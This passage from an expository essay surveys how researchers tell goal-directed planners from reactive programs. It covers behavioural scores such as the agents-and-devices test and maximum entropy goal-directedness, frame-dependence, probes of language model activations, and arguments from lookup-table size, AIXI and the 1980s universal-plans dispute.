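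Another common answer is that training and natural selection reward results, so they would weed out agents with utility functions about twitching. This is plausible, but it adds the premise that Shah said was missing. It also doesn't settle what kind of program the agent runs, because pressure towards better choices needn't favour a program that looks ahead. If dirt became rarer, a designer who cared about points would want to fix the compiled cleaner, and could do that by changing the 3 to an 11.

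### Agency as an abstraction for computer science

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) uses "abstraction" in a more practical sense. It argues that agency should join the concepts that computer scientists use to organise their work, such as the procedure, the file and the process. An operating system uses processes to keep running programs apart and to divide memory and processor time among them. Foster distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal.

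Foster's working definition has four parts, (G, Π, M, E). G is a goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the agent runs. M is memory, and E is the set of actions and observations through which the agent interacts with its environment. Foster deliberately leaves the definition informal and doesn't specify what inputs Π takes or what it means to satisfy a goal.

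This list doesn't include a utility function, and Foster doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. He follows Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who argued that people with limited time and information look for a good enough option instead of the best one. Foster thinks that whether an agent's decision is correct may likewise depend on what it knew and had the resources to compute.

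The proposal covers execution, interfaces, correctness, oversight, coordination and persistence. Under execution, for example, an operating system can stop a process that exceeds its memory limit, regardless of its purpose. Foster wants agents to have budgets that they can weigh against the value of a goal, and mechanisms that intervene before the money runs out. He cites documented failures of deployed agents but acknowledges that systematic study of them is still developing.

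Unlike the trivial utility function, this abstraction excludes many systems. A robot on a predefined path isn't an agent, and neither is a language model without memory or a program that applies fixed corrections to a cluster of servers. Foster puts systems on a scale that starts with fixed procedures, followed by policies with adjustable parameters, then planners, and finally open-ended policy generation. The compiled cleaner is a fixed procedure, while the calculating cleaner is a planner. It doesn't reach open-ended policy generation because its designer supplied a complete model of the two rooms. The two cleaners can have the same agent function, so Foster's scale must classify programs by how they produce behaviour.

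Foster's claim that a generated policy "does not exist in advance" is harder to accept as it stands. A program and a machine together determine an agent function before the agent acts, and Foster himself notes that a trained model is a fixed function while it runs. But there is no description of the policy that people could read and check in advance. The lack of one may be reason enough for new engineering tools, since a designer can inspect the compiled cleaner's single threshold before switching it on, but can't list what an open-ended agent would do with every web page it might read.

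## Tests of which description fits a given behaviour

Someone who has watched a thing move can compare how well a fixed rule and a goal would each have predicted its path. Several researchers have expressed this comparison as a number. They have to choose which rules and goals to allow and how to weigh them, and these choices can reverse the result.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) aims to give a mathematical version of Dennett's choice between stances. It calls a system a "device" when it is described by its input-output mapping, and an "agent" when it is described by the function it optimises. Every system can be described in both ways, so the paper's test produces a probability that depends on the observer's starting assumptions.

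The observer first lists possible device descriptions. Each description d gives a probability for every next action, given the history so far, and has a prior weight w_d. The device side's probability for the actions that the system took is a weighted average:

M_d = Σ w_d P(actions | percepts, d)

The agent side uses a list of utility functions. For each function u, the observer works out the best action at every step, and assumes that the system takes it with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise:

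M_g = Σ w_u P(actions | percepts, u)

Each side starts with a probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = ½M_g / (½M_g + ½M_d) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next action can depend only on its last action and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 contexts. In each context, all ways of dividing the probability among the four actions start out equally likely. An agent's goal is to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, and each of these four goals has a weight of 1/4. All values of ε from 0 to 1 start out equally likely.

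Suppose the triangle is in an empty corridor, already facing right, and takes ten steps towards the magenta balloon without reaching it. The other balloons are behind it. If the triangle is a device, the first step right has a probability of 1/4 and each further step is more probable than the last, so the product is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, or 0.0035. If it is an agent whose goal is the magenta balloon, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 0.0227, and the other three goals add almost nothing. The probability of "agent" is therefore 0.0227/(0.0227 + 0.0035), or 87%.

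If the magenta balloon were also behind the triangle, the value for the device description would still be 0.0035, but the value for the agent description would be about 0.0000015. The probability of "agent" would drop to 0.04%, even though the triangle had moved in the same way.

Orseau and colleagues report the following results. The middle columns give the negative natural logarithm of the probability each side assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

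| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | under 1 in 10 million |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 100% |
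| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The test classifies the path that changes direction as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. With a fixed goal, the number for "agent" is 92.14 and the test clearly favours "device". The test also allows only two descriptions, and both fit the random path poorly. Giving each action a probability of 1/4 at every step would produce 138.6, which is better than the number for either description. The 92% for "device" therefore means only that it fit the random path less badly than "agent" did.

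Priors are harder to choose for systems in general. One option is to give each device a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. But such a program can contain a planner and a utility function, so the device side can describe any agent with a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but the agent side isn't penalised for computing its optimal actions, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated utility functions, such as 2 to the power −2ℓ. It is unclear what would determine the right size of this penalty.

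The test can't tell a planner from a reactive program with the same outputs, because its formulas use only percepts and actions. Orseau and colleagues seem happy with this. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without tree search. They call it entirely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its list of weights. Conversely, a planner that earned points for running in circles would count as a device on this grid, because circling isn't one of the four goals.

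### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the baseline instead of a list of devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high if we can predict an agent's decisions much better than chance by assuming that it optimises a utility function U.

To calculate it, they need to know what U predicts about an imperfect agent. For each level of expected utility that some agent function can reach, they take the function that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. These functions form the maximum entropy policy set ("policy" is their word for an agent function), which runs from the worst possible performance, through uniformly random choice, to the best. Choosing the most random function at each level avoids assumptions about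 behaviour that U doesn't imply.

The score of an agent function π is

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π′(a) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E averages over what happens when the agent follows π. For each decision, n is the number of available actions and π′(a) is the probability that π′ assigns to the action taken. The maximum is over all π′ in the set.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Members of the set move towards the cheese with probability

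e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly U affects the choice. At β = ln 2 this is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average log probability of its moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

A mouse that always turns right is just as easy to predict, but it scores 0 because it gets the cheese half the time and no member of the set predicts its moves better than chance. MEG therefore measures how well a particular goal predicts behaviour, not how predictable the behaviour is in general.

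A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The set includes levels of expected utility below random, where β is negative, and β = −ln 2 predicts this mouse exactly as well as β = ln 2 predicts the other one. A mouse that always runs away gets the maximum score of 0.69. Multiplying U by −1 reverses every preference but never changes the score.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits one intuition, since neither mouse's performance is likely to be an accident. They also describe a remedy, making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. The original version is fine for testing whether the cheese matters to the mouse at all, or for searching over many utility functions, where −U is as good a candidate as U. But it is flawed for checking a system for one particular harmful goal, because a system that reliably prevents the goal could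 score as high as one that pursues it. The remedy is simple enough to adopt for that purpose.

### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 in a cliff square and 1 anywhere else. Wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They calculated one score using the true reward function, and another by training a small neural network to find the utility function over states that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

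In one experiment, the agent chose the best action except for a fraction ε of the time. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score with the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0, and the score with the best utility function found fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, since a perfect agent scored 37.8. Perhaps the true reward predicts an agent that makes mistakes where they do little harm, whereas this one made them anywhere, including beside the cliff.

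The other experiment used perfect agents and enlarged the goal region.

| Goal squares along each edge | Score with the true reward | Score with the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier task gives less evidence of a goal, because more agent functions do well at it, and the score with the true reward mostly falls as expected. The second score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts it better. (In the first row the search did worse than the true reward. It guarantees only a lower bound on the best score.)

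This supports an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who ask in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* how anyone could establish whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. In CliffWorld, the agent was optimal for the whole goal region, yet its behaviour fitted a smaller one better. In their example of a maze without cheese, every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard note that this is also the highest available score, so a score of 0 can't show that a mouse has no interest in cheese. This example is less damaging because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none.

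The triviality objection returns if U is allowed to depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic agent function then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables, such as states of the grid, that exclude the actions. The score is therefore relative to the chosen variables, and it may be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something they don't include.

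A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare an agent's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose random two-block towers average 15 cm and an agent is able to build one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17 cm, its score is 2/3. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score, so a system that works against the goal no longer looks like one that pursues it. In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested several language models, estimating their abilities from separate subtasks such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

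Neither score can distinguish a planner from a reactive program with the same agent function. The compiled cleaner and the calculating cleaner, for example, would get identical scores for any utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but it would not distinguish the two cleaners.

### An attempt in larger environments

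Calculating MEG may be intractable in large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to replace the calculation with a trained classifier. They generate agent functions in three ways:

- Choose the actions at random.
- Choose a reward function at random, then find a nearly optimal agent function for it.
- Do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few states or transitions.

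One test defines the goal-directedness of an agent function as the probability that one method produces it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method does. Calculating this ratio directly is infeasible because it requires going through all possible reward functions, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from both methods is used to estimate it. If the classifier gives a probability p that an example came from the more goal-directed method, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). A p of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

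In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was how often an agent function stayed in the same state, which optimal ones did less often than random ones. Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate agent functions trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, but further tests raised doubts about what the classifiers had learned.

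Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in trained agent functions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed, though they should have fallen. Swapping actions while keeping the taxi still wherever it had been still before also made no difference. The classifiers seem to have learned how often the taxi stays put. Xu and Rivera say this test failed and call their generalisation results in Taxi inconclusive.

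One of their tests used tree search, which explores possible futures before each move, to produce new agent functions from the trained ones. They expected the search versions to be rated more goal-directed than the originals, but the ratings were about the same. The classifier received only the resulting actions, so it could detect search only if search changed those actions.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one or ten random tokens, which Xu and Rivera treat as an analogue of sparse reward. A classifier given the models' internal activations could tell the versions apart, even after training on a different set of problems. Because it uses activations, such a classifier could in principle separate two programs with identical outputs. But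 this one learned to recognise a training method, and the experiment did not connect that method with lookahead.

### Agency as relative to a frame

All these tests depend on something the observer chooses, such as a list of goals or a set of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They take the four conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues' (2009) definition of agency and claim that each depends on a choice the observer makes. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

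Testing a description first requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of either the person or the surroundings. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice can change which agent function is optimal. The boundary also mattered for the cleaner, since moving its counter to the wall made its agent function memoryless.

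An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of the ball. Kenton and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm for finding agents in a causal model, and its result depends on which variables the model contains. In MacDermott and colleagues' example of the mouse and the cheese, the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller labels some variables as "mechanisms", even though the models with and without the labels are essentially the same. Mechanism variables determine how the other variables behave.

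Requiring an agent to have a goal is open to the triviality objection that any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal. An observer therefore needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones. This principle could be simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness for prediction.

Finally, an agent must adapt its actions to its inputs. The cleaner's four rules produce Suck in a dirty room and a move in a clean one, so the cleaner adapts if any change in output counts as adapting. But it always responds to the same percept in the same way, so an observer who requires the rules to change will say it doesn't adapt.

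Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that choices are needed, but their claim that these choices are arbitrary is harder to accept. Some choices lead to better predictions than others, and once everyone has agreed on the variables and the utility function, the mouse's score of 0.19 is no longer a matter of opinion. Speed in physics also depends on a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

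The choice of boundary also affects whether an observer can tell a planner from a reactive program. If the boundary encloses the whole program, the compiled and calculating cleaners have the same input-output behaviour. If the observer puts the stored dirt rate outside the boundary, the rate becomes an input that only the calculating program has, but the observer must already know the code to draw the boundary there.

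### Looking inside the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining the inside of an agent can show which description fits its behaviour. Systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then tried to train other classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights, but these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the networks don't encode their goals directly, though they accept that the classifiers may have been inadequate. The experiment also examined only raw weights, and a goal might be detectable elsewhere in a network.

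In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a full text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its behaviour mostly fitted that goal. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

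They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It located the agent and the goal approximately, but was poor at locating walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, which behaviour alone could not have shown.

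Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned in text and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

These results come closer to separating planners from reactive programs than any behavioural score, but they don't fully separate them. A program that recalls a stored route could also hold its next few moves in memory without comparing them with alternatives. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had read them, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the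 tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move.

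## Why the space of all agent programs is physically unrealistic

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent looks ahead because, on paper, every planner has a reactive double with the same agent function. The argument for this is short:

1. If there are finitely many possible percepts and finitely many time steps, an agent function is a finite list that pairs each percept history with an action.
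2. If programs may be of any size, one of them stores the whole list and looks up the action for the history so far.
3. A program that only looks up actions predicts nothing, so it is a reactive agent.
4. Every utility maximiser therefore has a reactive double that acts exactly as it does until the last step.

The logic is valid, but "of any size" includes programs too large for any machine to hold. Requiring agents to be physical objects rules out most of these doubles.

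### What a complete table requires

Physical sensors have limited resolution, so this part of the argument holds. It would fail for an agent whose sensor could report any real number, because the agent would have infinitely many percepts and no list could cover them all.

The finite horizon matters more, because it guarantees that every agent function has at least one program, which stores the function's table of actions. If the agent runs forever, the table never ends and no program can contain it. Most agent functions then have no program, even on a machine with unlimited memory. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Cantor's diagonal argument shows that infinite lists of actions can't.

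Looking up an action can be fast. A programmer can arrange the table as a tree in which each new percept selects a branch, so the program only has to store its current position in the tree. Each time step takes one move along a branch, however large the tree is, so memory accounts for nearly all the resources the table needs.

### The size of the table

The two-room cleaner has four percepts, so its table for T steps has 4 + 16 + … + 4ᵀ = (4ᵀ⁺¹ − 4)/3 rows. Each row takes 2 bits because it stores one of four actions.

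| Steps | Rows | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 21 bytes |
| 12 | 22 million | 5.6 megabytes |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 370 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ bytes |
| 133 | 1.6 × 10⁸⁰ | 4 × 10⁷⁹ bytes |

The table for 20 steps would fit on an ordinary disk. If each step takes ten seconds, the cleaner completes 133 steps in 22 minutes. The table for 133 steps has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (physicists usually estimate roughly 10⁸⁰).

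Leaving out histories that can't happen makes the table smaller. Only two percepts can follow each of the cleaner's actions, so for a given agent function the table needs only 4 + 8 + … + 2ᵀ⁺¹ rows, or about 4.2 million for 20 steps. But it still passes 10⁸⁰ rows at 264 steps, only twice the horizon of the full table.

The size of a lookup table depends on how many histories it covers and has little to do with how hard the task is. Drake University's course slides *Structure of Intelligent Agent* give the size of a full table for chess as at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries. The cleaner's untrimmed table reaches that size at 249 steps, although keeping two floors clean is far easier than playing chess.

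### Counting short programs

The cleaning agent's table can be compressed into a three-line rule, but a counting argument shows that the tables of nearly all other agent functions cannot be compressed.

There are 4⁸⁴ = 2¹⁶⁸ ways to fill in the 84 rows for three steps, and each gives a different agent function. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs have at most 100 bits (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰), and on a given machine, each program implements one agent function. So fewer than one function in 2⁶⁷ (about 10²⁰) has a program that short.

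Even small savings are rare. The rows of the table take up 168 bits, and by the same count, fewer than one function in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter than that. A working table also needs some code to read it, but this code is the same whatever the rows contain. So for nearly all agent functions, the lookup table is close to the shortest possible program. Changing the programming language changes which functions have short programs, but it can't increase the number of short programs.

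Good agents do not necessarily need enormous programs. Most of the 2¹⁶⁸ agent functions are arbitrary and useless. One might return Suck after one history and Left after another that differs only in whether B was dirty two steps ago, for no reason. Whether the functions that maximise utility have short programs depends on the environment and the utility function, not on how many functions are possible.

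### Perfect rationality and feasible functions

For a set of environments **E**, Russell and Subramanian write the agent function of a perfectly rational agent as

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

where the maximum is over all agent functions and V is expected utility, as before. The machine M doesn't appear anywhere in this definition. It does appear in the definition of the feasible agent functions:

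Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

The set of feasible agent functions is much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its value, but an agent function is feasible only if some program returns each action at the step when it is due.

Over a finite horizon, every agent function is computable because it can be written as a table, but a physical computer can implement almost none of them. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, which can hold at most 2 to the power 67 million different programs. The cleaner has about 2 to the power 179 million agent functions over just 13 steps.

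To show how f_opt can be infeasible, they imagine a personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A programmer can easily write a program that searches every line of play to the end and then makes the best move. This program doesn't implement f_opt, because the search takes far too long (elsewhere they mention a factor of 10⁵⁰) and the program produces a null action at step after step. When the flag on its clock falls, it has lost on time, but it keeps searching because nothing in it responds to that percept.

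The program does compute a function from each position to the best move, but an agent function also depends on the time and has to give an action at every step, including the steps spent thinking. Russell and Subramanian call a system "calculatively rational" if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started. They think much of AI had aimed for this property in the hope that faster methods would produce the choice in time.

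They also claim that no real program implements f_opt in a non-trivial environment. A lot depends on what counts as trivial. A cleaner with the right counting rule is a utility maximiser, and its program would fit in a few bytes. The claim is much more convincing for chess, where working out the best action takes longer than the game allows. (Choosing the best program from those that M can run leads to a different standard, bounded optimality.)

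### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the extreme case of perfect rationality. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes it as the policy with the best average performance over a vast range of environments, among all policies that a computation can approximate.

AIXI's world model is a mixture of every computable environment that meets a condition keeping the total reward finite, so its designer doesn't have to supply a model of any particular world. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. As AIXI makes observations, environments that assigned them a low probability lose influence. AIXI chooses its actions as in Hibbard's equations, but with this mixture as the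 model.

AIXI's definition gives it everything a utility-based agent needs except a program. No algorithm computes K for every environment, and the mixture has infinitely many members. According to Orseau and Ring, an agent built directly from the definition "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

AIXI's choices over its first 1,000 steps form a finite list, so by the table argument there is a reactive program that looks them all up in a table. Nobody has a general method for working out what to put in such tables, and no machine could store this one. Knowing that a program exists can therefore be no help to a designer.

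Orseau and Ring replace AIXI's unlimited set of policies with policies limited to a fixed number of computation steps between actions and a fixed number of bits of memory. Those bits have to hold both the program and its record of the past, so a larger program leaves less room for that record.

Orseau and Ring then go further by having the environment store and run the agent's program. In most models of agency, the program runs outside the environment, on a machine that the environment can't affect. In their model, the agent can't have more memory or computing power than the environment provides, and the environment can alter or destroy the agent.

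This undermines the table argument in another way, because an environment that contains the agent's code can respond to the code itself. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. So a lookup table and a planner that would choose the same actions could earn different rewards. That environment is contrived, but computing always has some physical effect, such as heat. If the planner warms the room, the table doesn't, and the temperature matters to anyone, the two are no longer equivalent. V(f, **E**) depends only on the agent function, which is reasonable as long as the agent's internal workings don't affect anything else.

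### The dispute over universal plans

In the 1980s, storing an action for every situation was a serious engineering proposal. Marcel Schoppers called such a store a universal plan. His robot would read its sensors, find its situation in the plan and perform the action listed there, without doing any planning while it ran.

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected that universal plans would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to primitive actions, which the agent can carry out immediately. (Without this restriction, the entry for a situation could simply be "work out what to do".) His plans depend only on the current situation, so their size doesn't grow with the number of possible histories. But it does grow exponentially with the number of sensors, because n independent on-off sensors can distinguish 2ⁿ situations.

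He then compared the number of possible plans with the number of electronic circuits that could implement them. Suppose that a plan has only to say whether to act or not. With n sensors there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such plans. A circuit consists of gates with two inputs and one output each, and the number of different circuits with g gates is at most

16ᵍ (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from one of the g gates or n sensors, as does the signal that triggers the action. With 20 sensors, nearly every plan needs about 31,000 gates or more. With 100 sensors, it needs about 7 × 10²⁷. Accepting roughly correct actions wouldn't help much, since this is already the cost of a yes-or-no decision.

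As with the cleaner, most of the plans counted are gibberish. Ginsberg knew this, but argued that realistic plans would also be large. In one of Schoppers's examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a stored rule will send the robot back and forth. A person would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The right action depends on details such as where the baby is and whose baby it is.

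He conceded that an agent could store responses to all the reasonably likely situations, but he objected to covering every situation in advance. He also noticed a gap in his argument. A computer that runs a planner is itself a collection of gates, so the count seems to rule out planning too. He replied that people manage to figure out what to do, that programs could copy their methods, and that this depends on the world being predictable.

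Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that a predictable world would make short rules possible as well. The count applies to arbitrary functions, and the same reasoning would prove vision impossible because there are so many possible images. Real tasks have structure that lets a program treat huge numbers of situations alike. Chapman added that his own systems had some memory, which can greatly reduce the number of gates.

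Chapman supported this with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg had chosen the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Blockhead, whose central circuit has 152 gates, copies any stack it is given. Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

Blockhead uses a few visual markers, which work like fingers held on points in the scene. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds a block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of that one to the table, one at a time. It then adds the matching block to the new stack, moves the first marker up by one block and repeats until that marker is over empty space. The letters on the unwanted blocks don't affect what it does, so it never has to tell most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements apart.

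The figure of 152 gates is a little flattering. It leaves out the visual system, which finds the blocks and remembers where the markers are. That system also takes the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation's data, so it never has to interpret an image. Even so, nothing in Blockhead resembles a table with 10⁵⁶ rows, and it has no world model and predicts nothing. (Chapman rejected the label "reactive" for his earlier program Pengi. Blockhead is reactive in the sense that it has no lookahead.)

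By the end, the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described universal plans as a way to respond faster by using more storage. Schoppers found both extremes of this tradeoff undesirable and defended only an increase in storage. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching plans, which cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning.

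Ginsberg was right about functions in general and Chapman was right about the blocks task, but neither had a way to determine which other tasks resemble the blocks task.

### Small and fast at the same time

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom made part of the dispute precise by asking whether a universal plan can be small, fast and complete. A plan is small if its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the planning problem, and fast if its running time does too. It is complete if it eventually reaches the goal from every state where this is possible, though not necessarily by the shortest route.

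If either limit goes, such plans always exist. With unlimited memory, a decision tree can store an action for every state, and reading it takes only as many steps as there are facts to check. With unlimited time, a planner can search for the shortest route to the goal at every step, perform the first action and then forget everything. This program stays the same size however large the problem is. (It has to find the shortest route. A planner that accepts any route could undo at each step what it did at the last one, and go on doing so for ever.)

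With both limits in place, some problems have no complete plan, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A puzzle is solvable if some choice of values satisfies every clause. In the planning version, the agent sets each variable once and then ticks off the clauses that its choices satisfy. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked, with clauses that aren't in the puzzle ticked from the start.

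One environment and one goal therefore cover every puzzle with n variables, and no solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions. If a small, fast and complete plan existed for each n, anyone could solve these puzzles quickly by running it and checking whether it reached the goal. Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems above NP, would then collapse to finitely many distinct classes. Most computer scientists believe there are infinitely many.

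The result implies that such plans don't exist, not merely that they are hard to find. It also limits Chapman's reply. The puzzle environments are highly structured: a short description covers all of them, each action has at most two preconditions, and no action undoes anything. Yet they have no small, fast and complete plan. A short description of the world therefore doesn't guarantee a short, fast rule for acting in it.

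But the proof doesn't support Ginsberg's side either, because it applies to any small and fast program, including one that plans. An agent that has to act soon can't avoid the problem by planning first.

Jonsson and Backstrom also report a result by Bart Selman about stacking blocks. Under a similar assumption, some stacking goals have no small and fast plan that always uses the fewest moves. Chapman claimed that Blockhead always acts correctly, but it could do so and still waste moves. If it lost a point for every move, as the cleaner does, it would have to avoid all unnecessary moves to maximise utility. So a short rule may be enough to reach a goal even when no short, fast program can maximise utility.

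### Memory, heat and bandwidth

Polynomial limits describe how an agent's use of memory and time grows, but they don't determine how much of either a physical agent can have. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) assumes that anything in the physical world can store only a finite amount of information, process information only at a finite rate, and exchange it with its surroundings only through a channel of finite capacity.

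Finite capacity means that only finitely many percepts can reach the agent in one step, so a complete table exists for any finite horizon. But the agent's memory is also finite, so it can't store the table once the horizon is long enough.

Li also uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat released by erasing information. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a 20-watt computer can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If it planned for the cleaner by following all eight branches at every step, and erased just one bit for each branch, it could look 24 steps ahead in one second. Eight times the power would add only one more step, so energy limits exhaustive planning in much the same way as memory limits the table.

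The limit calculated here does not apply to all planners. A more efficient program can merge branches that lead to the same situation, and the cleaner's program only has to track how long ago the cleaner saw the other room. Landauer's principle also applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discarded information could in principle avoid this energy loss.

Raw percepts are also a problem because they hardly ever repeat. If 100 on-off sensors produced a billion random readings, the chance that any two matched would be about 4 in 10 trillion. An agent that recorded the right action for each exact reading would almost never reuse a record. Real readings aren't random, so this calculation overstates the problem. Li still reasonably concludes that agents have to group percepts and ignore most of the detail, as Blockhead did with the unwanted blocks.

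Li's larger claims are much more speculative. One is that any change in an agent's internal state has a maximum complexity, which Li postulates and calculates from the agent's power supply. But this complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes the change, and a short program can run for years and erase any number of bits. Li then concludes that physical limits make language and logic necessary, which goes far beyond the three limits.

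### Purely quantum agents

Adlam and colleagues agree that lookup tables are infeasible in complex environments. A table for choosing between walking to work and taking the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, timing, bus reliability and goals. But their main argument concerns copying. They claim that a purely quantum system can't be a utility-based agent, however much memory it has.

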